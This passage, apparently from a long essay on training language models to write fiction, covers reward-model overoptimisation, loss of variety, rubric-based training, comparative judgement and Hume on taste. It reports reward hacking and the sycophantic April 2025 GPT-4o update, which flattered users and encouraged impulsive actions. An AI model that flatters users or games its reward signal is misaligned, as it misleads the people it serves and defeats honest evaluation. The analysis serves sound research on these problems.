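- Extremal: a pattern that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down for unusual ones. Longer answers may be better up to a point, but training can go far past it.
- Causal: a feature accompanies quality without producing it, so adding more of the feature, as padding does with length, doesn't help.
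- Adversarial: the system actively manipulates the score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in quality mainly to the extremal version of Goodhart's law, since simple noise would reduce the gains without reversing them. It judges the models it tested too weak for the adversarial version and warns that its curves might not hold for more capable systems.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also occurs in direct preference optimisation, even though this method has no separate reward model to exploit. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

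Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for how the number of comparisons affects the result, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, now propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

More optimisation brings more gain up to a point, beyond which the comparisons don't contain enough information to support further gain. Adding comparisons raises this limit slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of their number. In the idealised formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%.

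Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and much smaller reward models. It fitted the peak gains well, even when realistic random noise flipped about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. The experiments reweighted or selected existing responses and did not train a language model on the scores.

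Both this study and the original use a reward model in place of people. They measure what happens when one model imperfectly copies another, but leave out cases where the labels don't match what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a separate source of overoptimisation, which could make the problem worse in practice than their curves suggest.

### Why the stories become alike

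A learned score can easily leave out variety, because variety is a property of a collection of stories and a reward model scores each story separately. The thousandth story about a lighthouse keeper gets the same score as an identical first one, although anyone who had read the other 999 would be tired of the subject.

Preference labels may also favour sameness directly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They report finding this bias in preference datasets and argue that it plays a central part in mode collapse, where a trained model keeps producing the same few outputs. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding, evaluators tend to prefer whichever response a base model, trained to predict text but not yet turned into an assistant,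 would have been more likely to write, even when both are equally correct.

A slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reward model has learned each text's quality plus a small bonus $\alpha$ for familiarity, measured by the logarithm of the text's probability under the starting model. With a penalty weight of β, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta} \times e^{\text{quality}(y)/\beta}$$

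For example, a starting model might write the familiar one of two equally good endings 80% of the time and the unusual one 20%. If α and β are both 0.1, the gap in score is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, so evaluators choose the familiar ending only about 53% of the time. But the exponent is 2, so training squares the odds, from 4:1 to 16:1, and the model then writes the familiar ending 94% of the time. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because the reward model already predicts evaluators' preferences correctly.

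Several studies have found a loss of variety after preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of questions in a truthfulness test produced answers that all meant the same thing. People may want that consistency for factual questions, so the figures are weak evidence about fiction.

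Evidence from human writing is closer to the evaluator's case. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that help from an AI system could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. A judge who compares an assisted story with an unassisted one, a pair at a time, could prefer the assisted story every time without noticing that the collection was becoming less varied. In the same year, Padmakumar and He found that essays written with help from InstructGPT were less varied in content.

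However, training does not always reduce variety by the same amount. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models, through successive stages of training and tests them on 15 tasks. The same training methods removed different amounts of variety depending on the data. Hamilton and Mimno likewise traced an open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* even finds that some models are more varied than the texts they are meant to match.

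Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining, which is to ask the model for a range of responses with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers at once worked about as well or better. Both requests can recover some variety, but the reward model still does not reward it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

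In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, it explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

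Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. These subjective reports were the only reason to hold back the update. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

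Much like our evaluator, the testers had noticed something they couldn't fully explain, and OpenAI gave more weight to approval it could count. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, also thought the biggest mistake was putting the automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the vibe checks.

The testers' judgement was less precise than it seems in hindsight. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell how reliable that feeling is. The users in the A/B test were also making quick judgements, but OpenAI had turned theirs into a number and had no comparable way to weigh the testers'.

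OpenAI had already put the standard into words in the Model Spec, its published principles for its models, which discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It said it would add one, and committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

### What the remedies can do

Developers have several ways to limit overoptimisation, and preference training would work much less well without them. The evidence for each is narrower than its popularity might suggest.

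In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It prevented some of the later decline in the gold score, but at a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can work well when the learned score's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

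The work by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL limit on the model's movement should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit by about 2.3. Developers would still have to find the right starting level by testing the results.

Fresh labels address the problem more directly, because evaluators can correct the reward model on the new kinds of output that training produces, as they did with the endless rallies in Pong. Gao and colleagues use their curve to predict the benefit of dividing the training into $k$ rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. The gold score should rise by

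$$\beta d \log k$$

With the earlier invented values and a distance of 5, four rounds would raise the gain from about 3.4 to 4.8. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. The extra rounds would not change the loss from ordinary noise.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical reason to keep updating the target. In their model, people can guarantee improvement if the system moves slowly and wastes no resources, and if each new target covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. Our evaluator might struggle to name those attributes, but she may be able to notice that recent stories have too much atmosphere and choose the tenser of two. Her choice gives the next reward model some of the same information.

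A third remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores by averaging them or penalising outputs on which the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that such ensembles can reduce overoptimisation. In the title of a 2023 study they cite, Eisenstein and colleagues write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

In the example of the 100 stories, averaging four reward models with independent errors cuts the variance of the error to a quarter and raises the expected quality of the chosen story from 1.8 to 2.2. If the models share half of their error variance, the expected quality rises only to about 2.0, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.05. Real reward models probably share many of their errors, since Christian's team found that reward models' rankings of words agreed much more closely with each other than with people's rankings.

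All three remedies work better when the reward model predicts ratings badly than when the ratings themselves are a poor measure of quality. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, fresh ratings will favour it again, and the models in an ensemble trained on those ratings will all score it highly. A penalty can limit the damage by keeping the model close to an earlier, less flattering version. But to discover that the ratings are wrong, developers need other evidence, such as what happens to users over several weeks or objections that testers can't yet explain.

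## Should evaluators give bare choices, reasons or written criteria?

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but the company had no good way to weigh that feeling against A/B test results. The form in which developers ask for people's judgements partly determines what they can learn from them.

### Six ways to ask

Suppose our evaluator prefers the second story because its last line changes the meaning of its first line, but she hasn't worked out that this is why. A developer could ask her for any of six things.

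- **A choice between the stories.** This takes the least effort, and she doesn't need to know her reasons. Anything she responded to can affect the choice, including things she could never name. But one choice carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The two stories differ in hundreds of ways, so a model needs many such choices to discover that last lines matter.
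- **A score out of ten.** This can carry up to 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10), and unlike a choice it can show that both stories are bad. She has to hold the same scale in her head from one story to the next, though, which people do poorly.
- **A choice with a reason.** One sentence about the last line could save the model hundreds of comparisons. But the jam study suggests that asking for reasons first can change the choice, and the choice-blindness experiments show that reasons given afterwards may be invented.
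- **A written rubric.** She writes it once, and other people or models can apply it to any number of stories. It holds only what she can state in advance.
- **Comments in her own words.** A page about one story can explain how a clue in the second paragraph spoils the ending, which a general rubric would probably miss. It takes her much longer than a choice, and a model has to interpret it before anyone can train on it.
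- **An edited version.** If she rewrites the last line, the original and the edit form a pair that differs in one place, so the model can see where the fault was without any explanation.

Editing demands the most skill, because the evaluator has to write a better line, not just recognise one. It also can't fix a story with a bad premise. But professional writers can edit enough text to be useful. In a 2024 study, Tuhin Chakrabarty and two colleagues had 18 of them edit more than 1,000 paragraphs written by language models, and sorted the faults the writers corrected into seven kinds, such as cliché and needless exposition.

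### Marking without a mark scheme

Schools have tested how far bare choices can go. In comparative judgement, examiners look at two pupils' scripts and say which is better, without a mark scheme, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The idea comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. In the simplest version of his model, the impressions vary independently around each item's true value $\mu$, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$:

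$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. If script A is one $\sigma$ better than script B, examiners should prefer A about 76% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model uses the sigmoid instead of $\Phi$, and after rescaling the two models give almost the same results.

In 2012 the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt described an adaptive version, in which a computer pairs scripts that seem close in quality, because an examiner's choice between an excellent script and a terrible one would add little information. In one trial, 54 judges compared the writing of about 1,000 children aged nine to eleven, and the scale had a reliability of 0.96, a level that essay marking rarely reaches.

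That figure comes from a formula that compares the spread of the scripts' estimated values, $S$, with the typical error in those estimates, $E$:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{S^2 - E^2}{S^2}$$

With a spread of 2 and an error of 0.4, for example, reliability is (4 − 0.16)/4, or 0.96. Tom Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, argued in 2015 that adaptive pairing exaggerates the spread. A script that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other apparent winners, and losing to one of them barely lowers its estimate. In his simulations, reliability was well above zero even when the examiners chose at random. If the true spread in the example were 1, the same error would give a reliability of 0.84.

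It is safer to have two separate groups of examiners judge the same scripts and to correlate the results. The method still performs fairly well without adaptive pairing, but it needs many comparisons. San Verhavert and colleagues combined 49 assessments in 2019 and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. At 30 comparisons per script, 1,000 scripts need 15,000 comparisons, since each comparison involves two scripts.

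These results are compatible with the story comparison, in which two students agreed only 51.9% of the time, because the school scale averages many judgements and children in the same year differ much more in how well they write than two competent language models do. High reliability doesn't prove accuracy here either, since a shared liking for neat handwriting would also raise reliability. A pupil also can't learn from the scale why her script came 400th.

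### Training a writer on a rubric

She could learn this from a rubric, and developers now also use rubrics as training targets. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model usually scores each output against the criteria, and the scores serve as the reward.

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) trained writing models with four and eight billion parameters and gave each writing request its own rubric. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the rubrics in three steps. It proposed 15 to 20 qualities that might matter for the request, merged them into five to eight, and described what a text must show to earn each band of marks. For an argument, for instance, evidence that supports the conclusion can earn more marks than evidence that is only relevant. The writing model received the rubric before it started writing. Qwen3-32B also wrote the example texts for the first stage of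 training and graded the writing model's attempts in the second.

On WritingBench, a test with 1,000 requests, the smaller model's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863 and the larger one's from 0.713 to 0.871. The results depended heavily on how the rubrics were made. After the first stage, the smaller model scored 0.816 with rubrics made in three steps, 0.719 with rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step, and 0.725 with no rubrics.

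In the rubrics, a quality's weight depended on how many bands Qwen3-32B happened to write for it. Each band covered two marks, so a quality with eight bands was worth 16 marks and one with five was worth 10.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used one rubric of 13 criteria for all stories. They first tried training on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, as we would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory. The team therefore started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, giving the newest half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the earlier ones.

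For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on each criterion. A story's reward is its weighted share of wins. Suppose three criteria are active, with a weight of 0.5 on the newest and 0.25 on each of the others. If a story beats six of the other seven stories on the newest criterion, three on the second and four on the third, its reward is 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 4/7, or about 0.68.

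Comparisons have an advantage over marks here because they always produce a loser, so the model can still learn what to improve when every story earns nearly full marks. Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to judge one criterion at a time. If a judge weighs $K$ criteria equally in a single verdict, the verdict carries roughly $1/K^2$ as much information about any one of them as a separate comparison would, or about 0.6% with 13 criteria.

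The trained four-billion-parameter model beat its original version in 73.9% of comparisons on a fiction test judged by GPT-5.2. A model trained in the ordinary way, on marks from a fixed rubric, won 57.5%. Most of the difference seems to come from training with comparisons instead of marks. Training with comparisons but without gradually introducing the criteria reached 69.6%, while introducing them gradually but using marks reached only 55.7%. On a test of medical advice, gradual introduction with marks did almost as well as the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that marks are more trustworthy there because medical criteria, such as whether the answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check. If so, comparisons would be most useful for the qualities that are hardest to define.

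The team chose an order that starts with the basics of storytelling and ends with originality. Three random orders did as well or better on the fiction test, so the model apparently didn't need to learn plot before style.

### Was the final test independent of the rubric?

Neither system derived its standard from a particular person. In both projects, the models could get better at satisfying rubrics without producing writing that people preferred.

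This remains possible for Writer-R1. WritingBench also scores each text against criteria written for that request, so the test closely resembles the training. The trained models also received a generated rubric with each test request, so the main comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the rubric. Zhao and colleagues asked four experts to score the texts without knowing which model had written them. The experts' average rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger. The experts applied the benchmark's own criteria and scale, so their scores are good evidence that a language model hadn't simply misjudged how well the texts met those criteria, but weaker evidence that the texts were better in ways the criteria omit.

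The evidence for the other system is stronger because its evaluators also answered an open question about which story was better overall. Three professionals each compared 500 pairs on this question and on six separate qualities, without knowing which model had written which story. They preferred the trained model's story overall 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. On the separate qualities, they preferred it less often, between 61.5% and 66.5% of the time. Several small advantages may have added up, or the stories may have improved in some way that none of the six questions covered.

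Even so, the professionals compared the trained model only with its original version, not with the model trained on a fixed rubric. The evidence that the new method is better than the ordinary one therefore comes from language models. Their rubric scores can disagree with their preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons on another writing test, yet gave them slightly lower rubric scores than the original's, 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100.

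### Where the reasons come from

Records of expert choices rarely include reasons, so developers sometimes have a model supply them. *Rewarding Creativity* started with more than 4,000 unexplained choices that professional screenwriters had made between pairs of stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept its reasoning only when it chose the story the screenwriter had preferred both times. This left about 1,400 examples, roughly a third.

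Those explanations may not be the screenwriters' own, since two judges can choose the same story for different reasons. The filter also removed the pairs where the screenwriters saw something that Gemini missed, which are the most likely to contain unstated knowledge. The researchers still used the screenwriters' choices on those pairs in a later stage of training, where the reward model had to produce its own reasoning and was rewarded only for reaching the right verdict.

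Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested what written comments add when the judge who made the decision also writes them. They imagined an expert whose judgement is good but who has time to read only a small share of a model's output. A weaker model does most of the grading and learns from the expert's comments in a loop:

1. The writing model trains on the weak grader's scores.
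2. The expert reviews some of the new outputs, with detailed comments and a score out of 100.
3. The weak grader learns from those reviews, and training continues.

In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training directly on roughly 100,000 expert scores raised the expert's ratings by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method that needed less expert input achieved.

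| How the weak grader learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It received only the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| It received rubrics based on the expert's reviews | Up to 35%, with a fiftieth of the reviews | About 35%, with a thirtieth |
| It trained on the expert's full reviews | About 80% with a twentieth, 100% with a third | 100% with a tenth |

Rubrics helped with the stories in the first round, but once the writing model had learned to satisfy a rubric, revising it helped little. For the plans, rubrics did no better than the instructions alone. Training the grader on full reviews worked much better, perhaps because the grader could learn habits of judgement that nobody had summarised.

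The comments were essential. A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as many reviews as the most expensive version, was overoptimised within 200 steps in every round. When Ye and Benton gave the grader only the comments, it learned as much as it did from comments and scores together. This would be convenient for a human expert who dislikes giving numbers.

But the experiment didn't include a human expert. Claude writes out its reasoning before it scores a story, so its comments may contain most of what its score depends on. Our evaluator decides first and may have little to say, so a grader trained on her comments might miss whatever she couldn't put into words. The same Claude model measured the final improvement, so the percentages show how well the writers learned to produce stories that model scores highly. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for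 a human expert, and they ran each method only once or twice.

A lot of work also remains despite the savings. The version that recovered 80% with the least work began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 in each later round. If each review took ten minutes, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours.

### Do rubrics miss how qualities interact?

Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *Creative Quality Alignment* that separate criteria are the wrong way to describe good writing. A character's psychology affects which events are plausible, the events affect the tone, and the tone affects the theme. A rubric that scores each quality separately and adds up the marks leaves out these connections, whatever weights it uses.

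They had themselves tried a rubric that divided each of six main qualities into two or three smaller ones, and some of those again. Annotators could tell that a paragraph didn't work as a whole, but they couldn't honestly assign the fault to any one item.

The argument holds for rubrics that add up marks, since a sum can't capture a surprise that works only because the clues were fair. But a rubric can instead multiply the marks for clues and surprise, or include a criterion such as "the clues prepare the surprise". A judge can also read all the criteria and then give a single verdict. Even simple sums can work well: Dawes's often predicted outcomes better than experts did, although they ignored every interaction. So rubrics can miss something, but we need measurements to know how much that matters.

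Zou and Xu instead propose training models on experts' worked reasoning. An interviewer discusses particular decisions in a story with an expert and keeps asking about skipped steps, stopping when further questions would only produce invented reasons. An hour of conversation produces about 10 to 20 examples, so the hundred or so in their dataset would take five to ten hours. They say the best examples show the expert changing their mind, in the form "at first I thought X, but given Y, I chose Z".

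The interviews resemble those with the neonatal nurses and seem a promising way to recover reasons that an expert would leave out of a written account. But Zou and Xu exclude pure intuitions, such as "this sentence doesn't read right", because they think nobody can turn them into reusable reasoning. Our evaluator's judgement might be one of these intuitions.

The evidence that the training works is weak. They trained a model with seven billion parameters and tested it on 20 pairs of options, each pair for the same moment in a story. The test measured how strongly the story's context favoured the better option over the worse one. This improved after training, with a one-sided p-value of 0.041, meaning that chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large about 4% of the time. But they tested the model at seven points during training and chose which one to report by its p-value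 and effect size. Only two of the seven had p-values below 0.05, and the result would probably not be significant after correcting for the repeated testing.

A control test with factual questions showed no improvement, which fits Zou and Xu's claim that the effect is specific to literature. They also planned to check, without using their own test items, whether training made the model give higher probability to the real next passages of published stories. It gave them lower probability, and the drop was slightly larger than for factual texts. Zou and Xu reply that training can make a model better at telling good options from bad while lowering the probability it gives to text in general. That may be true, but the main claim then depends on the 20 pairs. No human rated the results, and no model trained on a rubric took the same test, so the experiment doesn't show that worked reasoning is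 better than a rubric.

### Why write the criteria down?

People can read written criteria, argue about them and change them. In the rubric that Ying's team used for creative writing, using a word like "quantum" outside science counts against a text. A novelist writing about two physicists in love can find that line, object to it and ask the team to delete it. If a reward model had learned the same bias from preference labels, she would need experiments like the search for the words each model favours most to discover it, and the developers would need new labels or new training to remove it.

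This advantage doesn't depend on the criteria being complete. It matters most when the standard affects people who had no part in setting it, such as pupils who sit an exam or people who use a chatbot. But publishing the criteria also helps anyone who wants to exploit them, as the essay graders' critics did. Nor does it guarantee that a model trained on them will follow them.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is a prominent example of a written standard. It covers conduct much more than style, but Anthropic faced the same choice between criteria and judgement in writing it. The earlier version was a list of principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new version is meant to teach the model why it should act in certain ways. According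 to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document to create training data and rank responses. It therefore works partly as a long rubric that a model applies.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) compares guiding a model by clear rules with guiding it by "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually". It says rules are transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can do harm. Judgement adapts to new cases but is harder to predict and evaluate.

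Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, and says it will try to explain the rules it does impose. One of its reasons is that the effects of training on a narrow rule might spread. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. The document presents this as a risk but reports no experiment measuring it.

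Firm rules are still useful when mistakes would do serious harm, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people would have more reason to manipulate the model without a fixed commitment. The constitution therefore includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons.

Outsiders have already examined and assessed Claude's constitution, as people can with a written standard. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes individual passages and assesses them, approving, for example, of the rule that Claude should be open about giving less than its full effort. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany points out that the constitution even discloses things that might embarrass Anthropic, such as the general priority of the company's interests over those of users, though he thinks its transparency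 could have been more meaningful.

The constitution's reasons for using firm rules also suggest which standards for judging stories should be absolute. "Don't copy a published text" suits an absolute rule because violations are serious and fairly easy to check, and rewarding a system for high scores can encourage them. Good prose can't make up for breaking such a rule. "The ending should surprise the reader" would be a bad absolute rule because some of the best endings are ones the reader has dreaded from the first page.

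## Whose sense of quality should a model learn when evaluators disagree?

Suppose a second evaluator, as experienced as the first, reads the same two stories and prefers the other one. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since people also contradict themselves from one week to the next. But if both evaluators repeat their choices a month later, a developer who trains one reward model on both records has to side with one evaluator or compromise. Developers usually combine everyone's labels into one dataset, and in doing so they also decide whose taste counts.

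### Hume's qualified judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), starts from two common beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that a feeling can't be mistaken, because it refers to nothing beyond itself, so people should keep to their own taste and leave other people's alone. The other is that some preferences are absurd. Hume compares ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton to saying that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He observes that people treat all tastes as equal when two works are close in quality, but forget this principle when the works are far apart. The near-unanimous vote in Pirsig's classroom and the students' disagreement about competent stories both fit this pattern.

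He also saw that people can praise the same qualities and still disagree about particular works. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, but when critics turn to particular cases, they find they meant different things by these words. Every evaluator could therefore approve a rubric that asks for "elegant prose" without settling any of their disputes.

Hume's solution is to give authority to the best judges. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) lists the five qualities they need: delicacy of taste, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. Hume calls the joint verdict of such people "the true standard of taste and beauty".

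Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste the wine in a large cask. Both say it is good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The bystanders laugh at them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

Hume would have thought poorly of labels that evaluators produce in a few seconds. He says that a "flutter or hurry of thought" accompanies the first reading of any work and confuses our feeling for its beauty. Practice makes a judge's feelings clearer, but he thinks even practised judges should read an important work more than once.

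### How do we find the good judges?

The usual objection is that Hume's definition is circular. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. A developer who hires experts in good writing has the same problem if the only evidence of their expertise is that they like texts the developer already thought were good.

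Kivy replied that we can check for most of the qualities without knowing which poems are good. For example, we can find out whether someone reasons well or is prejudiced. He thought that only practice and comparison require us to identify good works first. Windsor objects that delicacy does too, because Hume means more by it than sharp senses. A man might detect the leather in the wine and enjoy it, so we can't tell from his palate alone whether he has good taste.

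Another philosopher, Jeffrey Wieand, pointed out that the circle affects only how we identify good judges. Their verdicts might still determine what is beautiful even if we had no way of finding the judges. But Windsor answers that a standard nobody can find is useless in practice, and that we would have no reason to believe it existed.

Windsor's own reply relies on Hume's point about time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. So we can identify some good works by their lasting appeal, without asking any particular judge. Critics can draw general rules from these works about what pleases people, and then test whether a judge responds to the same qualities when they are fainter or mixed with others.

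This breaks the logical circle, but the test is slow and less independent than it looks. Schools kept Homer on the syllabus and taught pupils to admire him, so his survival partly reflects teachers' approval. A judge who appreciates Homer may also have no feeling for a new kind of story. A developer could copy the test of the cask more directly by spoiling one clue in a good story and seeing which evaluators notice. That would identify people who perceive small differences, though it wouldn't show how much a spoiled clue should matter.

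Even well-qualified judges may disagree. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that their joint verdict sets the standard because it includes "blameless differences", and that the judges don't have to agree. The two men at the cask complained of different things, and both were right. If that reading is correct, a model of Hume's standard should sometimes report that good readers are divided about a story. An ordinary reward model can't do this because it gives each story a single number.

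### How one score hides a disagreement

Suppose 60% of evaluators slightly prefer story A, and the other 40% strongly prefer story B. The labels record only which story each person chose, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the gap in scores that corresponds to a 60% chance of choosing A:

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{0.6}{0.4} = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The gap would be the same if the majority loved A and the minority hardly cared. Suppose each person in the majority gains one point of enjoyment from getting their favourite, while each person in the minority gains five. B then provides more enjoyment on average (0.4 × 5 = 2 points) than A (0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points), but A still has the higher score.

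Training can magnify this modest majority, just as it magnifies a slight preference for familiar endings. If the starting model is equally likely to write either story and the penalty weight β is 0.1, a model trained to the optimum would write A about 98% of the time, although 40% of readers preferred B.

Three equally large groups of readers can disagree in a way that the scores don't show at all. If the first group ranks three stories A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B, then two-thirds of readers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Every reader is consistent, but each story wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, as it would if readers couldn't tell them apart.

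### Reward models as elections

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as who the evaluator was. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks items by a voting rule called the Borda count. An item's Borda count here is the average chance that an evaluator prefers it to another item. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give any item any score, so the result describes real reward models only approximately.

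The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of readers rank three stories A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each story wins.

| Story | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although 60% of readers prefer A to B. The fitted gap between B and A is about 0.3, so the model predicts that 58% of readers prefer B. If the developers had left C out, A would have scored higher than B. The order of two stories can therefore depend on which other stories were included in the comparisons.

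Readers who understood this could exploit it. If everyone in the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. Evaluators paid by the hour who never use the finished model have little reason to lie, but a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products might have one.

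Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. The developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. The majority benefits slightly, while poorer pupils may not find out how they could afford college. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

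Pooling evaluators' judgements ranks items by average benefit when individual differences behave like random noise that is independent and similar for every item. It fails to do so in the Pell Grant example because one identifiable group cares much more than everyone else about one kind of answer. But the paper that gives this example also warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If strength of feeling counted in full, a few readers who hated every story with a talking animal could keep such stories from everyone else.

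They propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each item. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, in which some labels record which response was more helpful and others record which was more harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One of the new models did so for 13% when it ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each predicted range. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68%.

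Ranking responses by their lowest scores makes sense when a low score means a response could hurt someone. For fiction, it would probably work badly, because it would penalise any story that some readers hate and reward stories that nobody minds.

### Trained writers and general readers

Hume's proposal matters most when qualified judges and the general public prefer different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found such a case. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the style and details of what the passage should contain.

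Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written passage, and in another the one closer to the author's style. The trained readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

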